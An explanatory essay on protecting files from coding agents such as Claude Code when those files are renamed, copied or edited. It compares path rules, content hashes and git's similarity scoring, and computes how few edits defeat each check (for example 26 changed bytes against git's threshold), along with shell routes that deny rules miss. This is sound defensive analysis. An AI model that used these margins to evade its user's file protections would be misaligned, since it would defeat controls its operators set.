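# Tracking protected files across renames by content similarity and provenance

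## Rules keyed to a file name, and what can happen to the file

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands on a user's computer. Users often want the agent to leave certain files alone, such as a file of passwords or the settings of a live service, so they write a rule. The rule usually identifies the file by its path, the chain of directory names that ends in the file's own name, as in `config/service.conf`.

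A protected file is one that a rule forbids an agent to read, change, move or delete. If the rule identifies the file by its path, it stops covering the file when someone renames it or an agent tidying a project moves it to another directory, even if everything that mattered to the rule's author is unchanged. The old path then leads to no file, or to a different one, which the rule now covers instead. Recognising a file after such a change is an old problem in computing, and the known solutions differ mainly in what they store: a path, a value computed from the file's bytes, a number assigned by the file system, or a log entry. The rule's key is whatever it stores to recognise the file.

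### How a path rule works

Anthropic documents the permission rules of its coding agent, Claude Code, in enough detail to use them as an example. Each rule names a tool and, in parentheses, what the tool may or may not touch. Suppose a user adds `Read(./config/service.conf)` to the deny list. When the model calls the Read tool with a path, Claude Code resolves the path and compares it with the stored patterns, checking deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules. The first match decides the outcome, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. Claude Code enforces the rules itself, so instructions in a prompt can change what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code permits.

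The Read rule protects a location in the directory tree, and this procedure does not check the file's bytes. The same rule also stops the Edit and Write tools from changing a file at that path or creating one there if none exists.

The patterns use the syntax of gitignore, the file that lists what the version control program git should skip. A pattern that starts with two slashes is anchored at the root of the file system, one that starts with a tilde at the user's home directory, and one that starts with a single slash at a directory that depends on which settings file holds the rule. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* gives the example of `.env`, a common name for files of passwords and access keys. A rule denying `Read(.env)` covers every file of that name in or below the current directory, but not one in a parent directory or another project. `Read(//**/.env)` covers files of that name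 anywhere on the file system. A file can therefore move within the covered area and stay protected, as long as it keeps its name.

A symbolic link is a small file that holds another file's path, so opening the link opens the other file. Claude Code checks both the path the model asked for and the file it resolves to. A deny rule applies if either one matches, while an allow rule applies only if both match, so a link in a permitted project directory doesn't give access to a key in a forbidden directory. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location.

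Deny rules cover less when the agent goes through the shell, the text interface for running programs. They apply to file commands that Claude Code recognises in the command text (the documented examples are `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `sed` and `tee`) and to files that a command reads or writes by redirection. They miss commands that read files without naming them and scripts that open files themselves. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for those cases, in which the operating system restricts the running process and any process it starts. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox also stores paths, which users list under `denyRead` and `denyWrite`, and Claude Code adds the paths from the permission rules. Because the sandbox still identifies files by path, it doesn't protect a file that was renamed before it started, unless the list denies the whole directory.

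Users can also add their own checks through hooks, which are scripts that run at set points, such as just before a tool call. Anthropic's example hook for protecting files compares only the target's path with a list of protected patterns and blocks the edit if one matches. A hook can run any code, so it could compare something other than the path.

Files are routinely renamed and copied during a working session. Anthropic's acceptEdits mode lets the agent run `mv` and `cp`, the commands for moving and copying, without a prompt inside the working directory, although deny rules apply in every mode. The documentation does not include `mv` in its examples of commands that a file rule covers, so it is unclear whether a deny rule on a file would stop the agent from renaming it. Even if it did, the rule would not stop a colleague, a build script or git from renaming the file.

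Lecture slides from UT Austin on agent permissions warn that "a path string is not a filesystem boundary" and advise resolving links before any check. This advice is sound, but the result is still a path, which gives the file's location at the time of the check and not its earlier locations.

### Name, inode and content

On Linux and other Unix systems, a file that appears as one item in a file browser consists of a name, an inode and content. The name is a directory entry that points to the inode, which is the file system's record of the file. The content is the file's bytes.

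*INODE(7)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual lists what a file's inode typically holds: the file's type and permissions, its owner, its size, several timestamps, an inode number, and a count of how many names lead to the file. The list does not include the names themselves. The inode number is unique only within one file system, so another file system may well use the same number for an unrelated file.

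The decision to keep names out of a file's record dates from early Unix. *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1974) describes the design of the file system, and *Highlights from ‘The Bell System Technical Journal’ 1978 The Unix Operating System* reproduces the passage on linking. It says that a file may appear in several directories under different names, that all the names have equal status, and that the file does not exist within any particular directory. Programmers now call these names hard links. A symbolic link contains a path to follow, but a hard link does not, because each name refers directly to the inode. Claude Code's documented checks cover symbolic links and directory junctions, a similar device on Windows. The documentation describes no check for hard links or for files that used to have another name.

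The three layers change independently, which is why no single key survives everything:

| Operation | Name | Inode | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename within one file system | new | same | same |
| Copy | the copy has its own | the copy has its own | same at the moment of copying |
| Edit in place | same | same | different |
| Replacement by another file | same | different | whatever the new file holds |

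The first and last rows come from the Linux manual's *rename(2)*. A rename gives the file a new name, possibly in another directory, and doesn't affect its other hard links. Programs that already have the file open keep their access. If a file already has the new name, the renamed file replaces it in a single step, so other programs never find the name missing. Some text editors save this way, writing the new version to a temporary file and renaming it over the old one, so the file system replaces the file when the user has only edited it.

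### Four things to protect

To judge whether a mechanism has recognised the right file, someone must first decide what the rule was for, and there are at least four possible purposes.

A rule may be meant to protect whatever file is at a given path, in which case the path is the right key. The settings file of a running service is a clear example, because the service will load whatever file is at that path when it next starts. If a new version replaces the old one, the new version needs the protection and the old one, now in an archive directory, probably doesn't.

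A rule may instead protect the stored object, which is the file that the file system keeps under one inode. For example, it may protect a log that a program is still writing to. The log is still the same object after it is renamed, and any new file created under the old name is a different object.

Licensed source code and the answers to a test need protection because of their text, whichever file contains it. A copy should therefore be treated the same way as the original.

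The last candidate is the information in the text. A customer list is just as confidential after someone has sorted it, translated the headings and turned it into sentences, even though no particular run of bytes has to survive those changes.

What a rule forbids often indicates which of these the user has in mind. A ban on editing usually protects the place or the object, since changing a copy leaves the original intact. A ban on reading usually protects the text or the information, since a copy reveals everything the original would. This is not always so, and a path rule does not record its purpose. `Read(./config/service.conf)` looks the same whether the user was worried about the service or about a password on line 12.

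### Two errors and a margin

A mechanism for recognising a protected file can make two kinds of error. In a false match, it mistakes an unrelated file for the protected one, and the agent meets a refusal or a prompt over a file it was entitled to use. In a missed match, it fails to recognise the protected file or a derived file (one whose content comes wholly or partly from the protected file), and the agent proceeds as if no rule existed.

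Whether a file counts as "unrelated" to the protected file or "made from it" depends on the rule's purpose. Suppose somebody moves the protected file away and puts a new one at its old path. A path rule now covers the new file and not the moved one. This is correct if the rule is meant to protect whatever is at that path. If it is meant to protect the stored object, the result is both a false match on the new file and a missed match on the moved one. Similarly, leaving a copy uncovered is correct if the rule is meant to protect the object, but is a missed match if the rule is meant to protect the text.

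Widening a pattern misses fewer protected files but blocks more harmless ones. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, denying `Read(*.env)` blocks every file whose name ends in `.env`, at any depth. This covers secrets files whose names begin in unexpected ways, but it also blocks `sample.env`, presumably a harmless template, so the example adds an exception, `Read(!sample.env)`. The exception also matches by name, so it applies to any file that is given the name `sample.env`.

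The evasion margin is the smallest change, in bytes, lines or operations, after which a mechanism no longer recognises the file. For a rule that stores one exact path, the margin is one operation and zero bytes, because a single rename is enough. The rule still matches however much the content changes, even if someone rewrites every byte at the old path. Evasion in this sense need not be deliberate, since a code formatter or a colleague renaming files can cross a mechanism's margin without knowing about the rule.

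### A running example

One invented file makes the margins comparable. `config/service.conf` is a configuration file of 100 lines, no two of them alike. Each line takes up 40 bytes including the line end, which makes 4,000 bytes in all. Seven things happen to it, each time starting from the original:

1. The agent renames the file and changes nothing in it.
2. The agent renames the file and changes one character in each of 30 lines.
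3. The agent renames the file and changes one character in each of 60 lines.
4. The agent renames the file and re-indents it, so that every line begins with different white space and otherwise stays as it was.
5. The agent moves the file away, and a new file with other content takes the old name.
6. The agent copies the file and leaves the original where it was.
7. The agent reads the file, writes the content out in other words under a new name, and deletes the original.

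How much actions 2 and 3 change the file depends on whether the change is measured in bytes or lines. Changing one character in each of 30 lines alters 30 of 4,000 bytes, or 0.75 per cent, but 30 per cent of the lines. With 60 lines, the figures are 1.5 per cent and 60 per cent. A mechanism that compares whole lines and one that compares short runs of characters will therefore give different figures for how much of the file is left. Re-indenting changes all 100 lines, though a person reading the two versions side by side might not notice a difference.

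The agent can do the rewording in action 7 only if it can read the file, either because the rule forbids only changes or because the agent reads the file by a route the rule does not cover. This is also the only action after which the old name, inode and text are all gone and only the information remains.

A rule that stores the exact path `config/service.conf` matches nothing after any of the first four actions, so the agent can read and edit the renamed file regardless of how much its text has changed. After the move and replacement, the rule covers only the replacement. After the copy, it still covers the original but not the copy. After the rewording, it covers a path with no file. If the user cared about the place, most of these results are acceptable, except that the agent could remove the file from that path. If the user cared about the text or the information, the rule fails outright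 in six of the seven cases. In the remaining case, the copy, it protects the original but leaves the same content unprotected in the new file.

Other methods identify a file by something other than its path. Exact content hashing stores a short value computed from all the file's bytes. Git's rename detection uses the lines or short pieces that two files share. Similarity digests and text fingerprints store a summary that changes little when the text changes little. An object ID is a number or label that belongs to the file itself. Provenance logs record which process read, wrote, copied or renamed what.

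## Exact content hashes

A cryptographic hash function takes any number of bytes and returns a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, which programs usually print as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 value. A rule can therefore store the hash of a file's bytes, called its content hash, instead of the file's path.

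A tool hashes the protected file once and stores the result. When the agent later asks for a file, the tool hashes it and compares the two values. If they are equal, the file has the protected content, whatever its name or directory. The tool has to read the whole file to hash it, though it can skip any file whose size differs from the original's. In Claude Code, a hook could do this before each tool call. It could also hash the text that the agent is about to write, and so detect an exact copy before it is created.

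### How git finds an unchanged file under a new name

Git already identifies every file it stores in this way. It calls a stored file version a blob and computes the blob's ID from the content. The SWHID specification describes the same method in *Core identifiers*, where the ID is the SHA-1 hash of the word "blob", a space, the file's length in decimal digits, a null byte and the file's bytes, in that order. SHA-1 is older than SHA-256 and returns 160 bits. For `config/service.conf`, the input begins with `blob 4000`. The input doesn't include the file's name, which git records separately in its directory entries, so a renamed file keeps its ID and two identical files share one blob.

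Software Heritage, which archives public source code, devised the SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID) to label its holdings. The scheme became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670, on April 23, 2025, according to Software Heritage's *One Year of SWHID as the ISO/IEC 18670 International Standard* (2026). The first edition contains ISO/IEC's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID) Specification V1.2* (2025), and the British standards body BSI also lists a version 1.3 in its catalogue. The identifier of a file's content currently includes the same value as git's blob ID, but Software Heritage calls this compatibility incidental and does not promise to keep it. Anyone with a copy of a file can compute its identifier without consulting a registry.

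Git keeps no record of renames. When a user compares two versions of a project, git lists the paths that have disappeared and the paths that are new, then has to work out which belong together. The source file for this step, which Hamano (2005) began, deals with unchanged files first. Git stores the vanished files in a lookup table under their blob IDs. It then looks up each new file's ID and, if it finds a match, records a rename with the highest possible score.

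Matching 1,000 vanished files to 1,000 new ones by hash takes 1,000 lookups, whereas checking every pair would take a million comparisons. Git then computes similarity only for the unmatched files, and skips that step if the user asked for exact renames only.

### Accidental and deliberate collisions

A collision occurs when two different files have the same hash, and it would cause a false match. Among *n* different files there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair collides by accident with probability 1/2^*b* if the hash has *b* bits. The chance of any accidental collision is therefore at most about *n*²/2^(*b*+1), a limit known as the birthday bound.

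A realistic value of *n* is 15.7 billion, the number of blobs from open source projects that Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) worked with in *Beyond Dependencies*. These blobs form about 1.2 × 10²⁰ pairs. SHA-256 has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible values, so the chance that any two of the files collide is about 1 in 10⁵⁷. With SHA-1 it is about 1 in 10²⁸. The risk is smaller for a rule with one protected file, because the rule compares every other file with a single stored value. With SHA-256 and the same 15.7 billion files, it is about 1 in 10⁶⁷.

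SHA-1 is vulnerable to deliberate collisions. The Git project lists several practical attacks, including one from 2017 that produced two valid PDF files with the same hash after about 2⁶³ operations. It therefore plans to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories in Git 3.0, which has no release date. As of September 2026, Git still defaulted to SHA-1, according to the software company DeployHQ. The SWHID standard also uses SHA-1 but adds a test for files built by the 2017 method. Under SWHID's *Terms and definitions*, a file that fails the test may have no valid identifier.

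These attacks require someone to prepare both files together, so they don't provide a way to match a file the user has already written. A collision would also do little harm under a rule that forbids reading, since it would only extend the ban to one more file. A collision matters more when a tool uses the hash to confirm that a file is still the approved one, because a different file could pass the check.

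### Many files with the same content

Identical files cause far more false matches than hash collisions do. *DéjàVu* (Lopes et al., 2017) examined 428 million files from 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding forks, which are declared copies of other projects, and found only 85 million distinct files. In JavaScript, 94 per cent of files were exact copies of the other 6 per cent. Java had the least duplication, at 40 per cent.

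Most of this copying had ordinary causes. The empty file alone had 2.2 million duplicates, and a file with a single blank line was also common. Many JavaScript projects stored the libraries they depended on alongside their own code. Frameworks such as Django and Angular generate the same starting files for every new project. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2019) found that the same files also recur across a very large number of commits, the saved states of a project, in the Software Heritage archive, which then held 4 billion unique source files.

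A content hash identifies a file's content but not a particular copy of it. Software Heritage compares its identifiers to an ISBN, which identifies a book but not the shelf where a library keeps its copy. Because a hash doesn't show where a file came from, Jahanshahi and colleagues looked up when each project had first committed a given blob and treated the earliest project as the origin. They found that 6.9 per cent of blobs had been reused in at least one other project.

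The same ambiguity arises in Git when several missing files are identical to a new one. Git gives priority to files it has not yet paired and files with the same base name as the new one, and it checks at most 100 candidates, so it can pair the wrong copies.

A duplicate is a false match only if the rule is meant to protect a place or a stored object rather than the text itself. For example, if a user creates `config/service.conf` by copying a template and writes the rule before editing the copy, the hash also matches the template, and the agent cannot read a file meant to be a public example.

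Empty files are the extreme case, since a rule that stored the hash of an empty file would block every empty file on the machine. Git has an option to exclude them from rename detection. A tool for protecting files could likewise refuse to store the hash of an empty file, and warn the user when other files in the project already have the same content as the file being protected.

### One changed byte

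The main weakness of exact content hashes is missed matches. Changing a single byte of a file changes about half the bits of its hash on average, as many as would differ for an unrelated file, so comparing the two hashes can't show that the files are nearly the same. Someone can therefore evade a match by changing one byte. Similarity digests avoid this by giving similar files similar values, but they produce more false matches.

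In the running example, the hash still matches the file after the plain rename. It does not match after the 30-line change, the 60-line change or the re-indenting, although the 30-line change altered only 30 of 4,000 bytes. When the agent moves the file away and puts another in its place, the hash matches the moved file but not the replacement. It matches both the original and the copy, but not the reworded version.

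If the user changes a port number in `config/service.conf`, the stored hash no longer matches the protected file, even at its old path. The tool must therefore store a new hash after each authorised change. It should also keep the old hashes if earlier versions are still confidential, so that it can recognise backups of those versions. A content hash is not a practical key for a log that grows every few seconds.

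Counts of copied code based on exact hashes also miss edited copies. Jahanshahi and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound because editing a copied file produces a new blob.

### Normalising the text before hashing

One remedy is to remove differences that don't matter before computing the hash. A tool can convert two-byte Windows line endings to the single byte used on Unix, strip white space at the start of each line, or run a code formatter and hash the output. It must apply the same steps to the protected file and every candidate.

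Stripping the white space before hashing solves the re-indenting case, since all 100 lines become identical again. It doesn't help with the 30 or 60 changed lines, assuming the changed characters are not spaces. Normalising removes the effect of certain kinds of change, but any other change, even to a single byte, still produces a different hash.

Each difference the tool ignores can also produce a false match. Indentation has meaning in Python and YAML, a common format for configuration files, so two files that differ only in indentation may behave differently. Ignoring indentation is reasonable if the rule protects a text from being read, but not if the hash is meant to confirm that a service will start with the approved settings.

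Lopes and colleagues used a much stronger form of normalisation, which they called a token hash. Their program removed comments and white space, split the rest into tokens (words, numbers and names), and hashed the counts of each token. The hash stays the same when a file is reformatted or its tokens are reordered. However, a configuration file with a timeout of 30 and a retry limit of 5 also has the same hash as one with those values swapped. Any two files that contain only comments have the same hash too, because the program removes everything in them.

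### Hashing in pieces

Another remedy is to split the file into pieces and hash each one, so that a change affects only the pieces it touches. How the file is split makes a large difference. Splitting `config/service.conf` into 400-byte blocks gives ten blocks of ten lines each. Seven blocks still match if the 30 changed lines form one run that starts at a block boundary, but none match if every block contains three changed lines. Even inserting one byte at the start of the file leaves no matches, because it shifts the content of every later block.

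Splitting a file at line ends avoids the shifting problem, because an insertion then changes only its own line. The table compares hashes of single lines with hashes of the whole file.

| What the agent does | Whole-file hash | Whole-file hash, white space stripped | Lines whose hash still matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renames the file | match | match | 100 of 100 |
| Renames it and changes 30 lines | miss | miss | 70 of 100 |
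| Renames it and changes 60 lines | miss | miss | 40 of 100 |
| Renames and re-indents it | miss | match | 0 of 100 |
| Moves it and puts another file in its place | matches the moved file only | matches the moved file only | 100 of 100 in the moved file |
| Copies it | matches both | matches both | 100 of 100 in both |
| Rewords it and deletes the original | miss | miss | probably none |

A rule based on pieces also needs a minimum number of matches. If a file has *p* pieces and the rule requires *k* of them to match, the agent must alter *p* − *k* + 1 pieces to make the rule fail. For a file of 100 lines and a minimum of 50, the agent must alter 51 lines, by as little as one byte each. The version with 30 changed lines would therefore meet the minimum, but the one with 60 would not.

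The new false matches come from pieces that many files share, such as blank lines, closing brackets and licence notices at the top of source files. A low minimum would therefore make unrelated files look protected. A higher minimum or longer pieces reduce this problem but also shrink the margin.

To build a hash tree, or Merkle tree, a program hashes each block of the file, groups the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. The Linux kernel's *fs-verity* documentation describes such a tree, usually with 4,096-byte blocks. With SHA-256, 128 hashes fit into each block, so a file of one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes) needs only three levels of hash blocks. To check one block of data, the system hashes that block and one hash block on each level, four in all, instead of reading the whole file.

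The tree saves time, but a rule that keeps only the root can't match an edited file, because changing one byte in any block changes every hash above it. If the rule also keeps each block's hash, a tool can tell which blocks have changed. This doesn't help in the running example, because the file's 4,000 bytes fit in a single block.

### Noticing a change and recognising a file elsewhere

Security software has long used hashes, but mostly for integrity checks, which detect whether a known file has changed. A mismatch is the warning sign, so it helps that changing a single byte causes one. A rule against reading a confidential text must instead detect known content in an unknown file. The warning sign is then a match, and a one-byte change to the file prevents it, so the rule fails.

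fs-verity, a feature of the Linux kernel, does the first job. Once a program enables it on a file, the kernel makes the file's content read-only and checks each block against the hash tree as it reads it. If the data on the disk no longer matches, the read fails. In the running example, the agent could not edit `config/service.conf` in place. It could still rename or delete the file, since fs-verity restricts neither, and a copy would be an ordinary file without the protection.

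fs-verity can also have the kernel check a digital signature of the file's hash. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this does not prevent someone from swapping two protected files. Each still has valid content after the swap, and the hash does not include the place where the file belongs. A program that needs particular settings at a particular path has to compare the hash with the value it expects for that path.

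The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), also part of Linux, can compare a file's current hash with a "good" value stored alongside the file. The project's overview, *Linux Integrity Subsystem*, lists its aims as detecting accidental or malicious changes and enforcing the integrity of local files. If the values differ, the system refuses access with the message "Permission denied", according to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation. IMA can also log the hashes it computes, which is one way to build a log that reveals tampering.

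IMA would therefore refuse access to a confidential file only after an unauthorised edit, whereas a ban on reading should refuse it from the start. The project describes its aims as complementary to access control, which determines who may open which file.

A tool can store both a path and a hash for each protected file and check the path first. If the file there has the stored hash, nothing has changed. If it has a different hash, someone has edited or replaced it. If the path is empty, the tool can search the rest of the project for the hash, much as git does, and move the protection to any file that matches. If nothing matches, the hash can't distinguish a deleted file from one that was renamed and had a single character changed.

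## How git scores the similarity of two files

Git has the same problem whenever someone renames a file and edits it before the next commit. Glodny (2025) explains in *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* that a commit is a snapshot of the whole project, although git's commands often display it as a set of changes. Git doesn't record renames, so it has to infer them each time someone compares two snapshots.

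Git matches unchanged files by their content hashes. For an edited file, it calculates a similarity score, which measures how much content two files share, and treats the pair as a rename if the score reaches a threshold. According to Git's documentation, git then marks the pair R for rename and adds the score, such as R100 for an unchanged file. Two users with different thresholds can get different renames from the same snapshots.

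### From bytes to a score

The first four steps below come from Git's source file for counting changes, and the last two from the rename code that Hamano began.

1. Git cuts each file into chunks. A chunk ends at a line end, or after 64 bytes if no line end comes sooner.
2. It hashes each chunk, including the line end, into one of 107,927 values.
3. For each value, it adds up the bytes of all the chunks that have it.
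4. It takes the smaller of the two files' totals for each value and adds these up. The sum is the number of bytes that the files share.
5. It divides the shared bytes by the size of the larger file.
6. It compares the result with the threshold and drops the pair only if the score is lower.

Let *a*ᵥ and *b*ᵥ be the two files' byte totals for the value *v*, and *A* and *B* their sizes. The score is then

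score = Σ min(*a*ᵥ, *b*ᵥ) / max(*A*, *B*).

A 40-byte line that appears three times in one file and once in the other adds 40 shared bytes, not 120. Git doesn't record where in the file a chunk was, and it compares chunks only by their hash values. A comment in the code calls the method an approximation that saves memory.

The default threshold is 50 per cent. Users can change it with the `-M` option, but `-M8` means 80 per cent, not 8 per cent. The calculation applies only to regular files, so git recognises a renamed symbolic link only if nobody has edited it.

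A tool that used this score to protect a file could store the table from step 3 and the file's size instead of its text. For `config/service.conf`, the table would normally have 100 entries, each with a hash value and a count of 40 bytes.

### How much editing the running example survives

Each line of `config/service.conf` is a single chunk and contributes one percentage point to the score, so the default threshold requires at least 50 of the 100 line hashes to match. The renamed file scores 70 per cent after the 30-line change and 40 per cent after the 60-line change. It still matches with 50 changed lines, but not with 51.

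Changing 51 bytes of a 4,000-byte file, or 1.3 per cent, can therefore break the match if each changed byte is on a different line. If the 51 bytes were adjacent, they would affect only two or three lines, and the score would be at least 97 per cent.

The agent can lower the score with even fewer changed bytes by replacing line ends with spaces. Each replacement joins two lines and so removes both of the old chunks. Twenty-five such replacements bring the score down to 50 per cent, and changing one more byte in any other line takes it below the threshold. The evasion margin of this file is therefore 26 bytes.

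Re-indenting the file changes every chunk, so the score is 0 per cent, the same as for an unrelated file. The counting code has no option to ignore indentation, so a separate tool would have to strip the white space first, as it would for a whole-file hash. The reworded version also scores about 0 per cent, and stripping white space would not raise its score.

### Additions and the check on size

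Before git counts any chunks, it compares the sizes of the two files. At the default threshold, it rejects the pair if the smaller file is less than half the size of the larger one. This saves time without changing any result, because two files can't share more bytes than the smaller one contains. A comment in the code describes a stricter rule, under which the difference must be less than half the size of the smaller file. Under that rule, adding 2,000 bytes to `config/service.conf` would already be too much, but the code allows up to 4,000.

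Adding text to a file can break a match even if every original line is unchanged. A 4,000-byte file still matches after gaining 4,000 bytes, because the original makes up exactly half of the new file, but if it gains 4,001 bytes, git rejects the pair based on size alone.

This result is reasonable for a program that looks for the next version of a file, since most of the new file's content is new. But it is poor for a rule against reading, because anyone who reads the larger file still sees all 100 lines. Dividing by the size of the protected file instead would give 100 per cent, no matter how much text the agent had added.

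Each changed line reduces how much the file can grow and still match. After *k* changed lines, the limit is 4,000 − 80*k* bytes, which is 1,600 bytes after the 30-line change. Deleting a line lowers the score as much as changing one, so a shortened file matches as long as it keeps at least 50 of the original lines. If the agent splits the file into three parts of similar length, none of them matches, even though together they contain the whole text.

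### Line order and files without line ends

Git ignores the position of chunks, so the agent can sort or reverse the lines of `config/service.conf` and the score remains 100 per cent. A whole-file hash would not match either version to the original. This tolerance is useful for a rule that protects text, but less useful where order matters. For example, two lists of firewall rules with the same lines can behave differently, because a program applies the rules from top to bottom.

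Cutting at line ends also stops an insertion from shifting the later chunks, but this doesn't help a file without line ends, such as JavaScript compressed into one long line. At 4,000 bytes, such a file consists of 62 chunks of 64 bytes and one of 32. An editor who replaced bytes without changing the length would need to alter 32 bytes, each in a different chunk, to bring the score below 50 per cent. But one byte inserted at the start shifts the content of every chunk, and the score falls to 0 unless the text is very repetitive. A byte inserted anywhere in the first 2,048 bytes is enough to bring the score below 50 per cent. The exception is a line end inserted exactly between two chunks, which becomes a chunk of its own and leaves the others unchanged.

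Binary files can fare better because the byte that marks a line end also occurs in them by chance. If all 256 byte values are equally common, the next line-end byte comes after 256 bytes on average, and the chunks after it match again.

Very short files are the most sensitive to small edits. A file that holds only a 40-byte access key is a single chunk, so changing any character of the key brings the score to 0. The score also drops to 0 if the key is unchanged but an editor adds a missing newline at the end of the file on saving, because the newline changes the chunk's hash value.

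### False matches from shared text and shared hash values

Two files can reach the threshold without either being a version of the other. Suppose two unrelated 4,000-byte source files begin with the same 2,000-byte licence notice. They share half their bytes, so git can report one as a renamed version of the other. An older file from JGit (2010), a version of git written in Java, opens with a licence notice of more than 40 lines. Configuration files made from one template cause the same problem if at least half of the text stays unchanged. Blank lines and closing brackets matter less, because git counts bytes and these lines contain only one or two.

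Very long files can also match by accident, because git has only 107,927 hash values for lines and counts different lines with the same value as shared text. For two unrelated files of 100 lines each, this adds about 0.1 percentage points to the score on average. If the hash spreads lines evenly over its values and all lines are equally long, unrelated files of 10,000 lines each score about 8 per cent, files of 100,000 lines score about 46 per cent, and files of roughly 121,000 lines reach the default threshold. A re-indented file of that length would match its original for the same reason, even if every line had changed.

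### The unterminated last line

Until early 2024, git's count left out the end of some files. The code stored a chunk only when it reached a line end or the chunk's 64th byte. If the file ended first, the code dropped the last chunk, of up to 63 bytes, but still included those bytes in the file's size. In a code change titled *diffcore-delta*, Newren gives the example of an 85-byte file with 12 lines, which could score 23 per cent instead of the expected 97 when only its first character was changed.

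The test that Newren added with the fix contains such a file. Each of its first 11 lines is one character and a line end, 22 bytes in all. The twelfth line has 63 bytes and no line end. When the first character changes, ten short lines still match, for a total of 20 bytes. The old code counted only those bytes, which gave 20/85, or 23 per cent, too low for a rename. Counting the last line as well gives 83/85, or 97 per cent.

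Newren found the defect while experimenting with converting parts of this code to Rust, and the fix took four lines. Git's release notes list the fix under version 2.43.2 and again under version 2.44, released in February 2024.

The defect did not affect the running example, which ends with a newline. Without that newline, git would have dropped 39 bytes from the comparison, lowering the score by about one percentage point. In a file of fewer than 126 bytes, however, the dropped chunk could be more than half of the content, and then no edited version could match at the default threshold. Tools that rely on an older copy of git still have this defect.

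### The same files in other tools

A rule that covers "whatever counts as a rename of this file" allows a different amount of change in each tool. Like C Git, the standard version, JGit's *SimilarityIndex.java* (2010) cuts files at line ends or after 64 bytes and divides the shared bytes by the larger file's total. According to the original commit message, JGit's output was "very close to C Git" on a handful of test commits. But the default threshold in JGit's *SimilarityRenameDetector.java* (2010) is 60, compared with 50 in C Git.

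JGit also considers the file's path, basing 99 per cent of the score on content and 1 per cent on the resemblance between the old and new paths. The path determines whether the files match when the agent changes exactly 40 lines of `config/service.conf`, because the content then contributes 59.4 points. If the new path is `config/old.conf`, the resemblance adds 0.7 points, JGit rounds the total down to 60, and the files match. If the agent moves the file to `archive/service.conf`, the resemblance adds only 0.53 points, JGit rounds the total down to 59, and the files don't match.

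The table gives the results for the running example, assuming that the agent also renames the file each time.

| What the agent does | Shared bytes as a percentage of the larger file | Git, threshold 50 | JGit, threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes 30 lines | 70 | match | match |
| Changes 40 lines | 60 | match | depends on the new path |
| Changes 50 lines | 50 | match | miss |
| Changes 51 lines | 49 | miss | miss |
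| Changes 60 lines | 40 | miss | miss |
| Re-indents every line | 0 | miss | miss |
| Reverses the order of the lines | 100 | match | match |
| Adds 3,000 bytes | 57 | match | miss |
| Adds 4,001 bytes | just under 50 | miss | miss |

JGit has its own size check. *Added file size based rename detection optimization* explains it with a 200-kilobyte file and a 50-kilobyte file. At a threshold of 60 per cent, they would have to share 120 kilobytes, which is more than the smaller file contains. In the running example, it takes between 2,600 and 2,668 added bytes to break the match in JGit, depending on the new path.

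Some differences favour JGit. It leaves the line end out of the hash, so the access key that gains a final line end still shares about 97 per cent of its content with the original, whereas git finds no shared content. JGit also uses about 2.1 billion possible hash values, which makes accidental matches between long files much less likely, although its hash function may still produce too many collisions, according to the message that accompanied the original code.

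Git and JGit also treat Windows line endings differently. In text files, both ignore the extra carriage return on each line when they hash and count, but git includes it in the file size. If the agent converts `config/service.conf` to Windows line endings, git divides 4,000 shared bytes by 4,100 and gets 97.6 per cent, while JGit finds the content identical. Git then needs only 49 changed lines to miss the rename, instead of 51.

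By default, JGit scores binary files but skips files above a certain size. Programs that use JGit can change the size limit and make it skip binary files too. A renamed file that JGit skips matches only if its content is unchanged, so a one-byte edit prevents the match.

In an exchange that Sohn (2018) forwarded to JGit's mailing list as *RenameDetector for class DiffFormatter*, one user pointed out that GitHub's default similarity threshold was 50 and asked for an easier way to configure JGit's. Gitea, a program for hosting git repositories, passes the threshold to git's own commands. Gitea's *Add git.DIFF_RENAME_SIMILARITY_THRESHOLD option* lets an administrator choose any whole percentage from 0 to 100, with 50 as the default, so the same pair of files can count as a rename on one Gitea server and not on another.

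Mercurial, another version control system, instead counts the bytes in matching blocks of lines. If those blocks must appear in the same order in both files, as in an ordinary diff, reversing the lines of `config/service.conf` would leave at most one matching line, about 1 per cent of the file.

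## Which files git compares, and how often its matches are right

Git skips most pairs of files when it calculates similarity scores, so two files can be very similar and still not be matched. It first lists the possible old names, called sources, and the possible new names, called destinations. By default, the sources are the files that exist only in the older snapshot, and the destinations are those that exist only in the newer one. A file with the same path in both snapshots is on neither list, however much its content has changed.

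### Files that never enter the comparison

Git's documentation describes three basic comparisons: between two snapshots, between a snapshot and either the working directory or the index (the list of files for the next commit), and between the index and the working directory. None of these covers a file that nobody has added to git. Many projects keep passwords and access keys out of git by listing the files that contain them in `.gitignore`, so git has no old version of those files to compare. Git's rename detection therefore can't follow some of the files that users most want to protect.

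The new name can be missing too. If the agent renames `config/service.conf` with plain `mv`, `git diff` reports only a deletion until someone adds the new file to the index. If the agent moves the file into a directory that git ignores, such as one for build output, the new file may never be added.

Users can also narrow the comparison by accident. When a command names certain paths, git ignores all other files before it looks for renames. If a file has moved from `config/` to `archive/`, a comparison limited to `config/` shows it only as deleted.

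### A refilled name and a copy

In the fifth action of the running example, the agent moves the file away and a new file takes the old name. The path then exists in both snapshots, so git doesn't consider it as a source. Suchánek (2025) reported a case of this in *Rename detection fails on symlinked files*. Git had recognised his renamed file with a score of 100 per cent, but it stopped reporting a rename after he put a symbolic link at the old name and amended the commit. Newren explained in the same thread that any other file at the old name would have had the same effect, because git by default treats two files with the same path as related.

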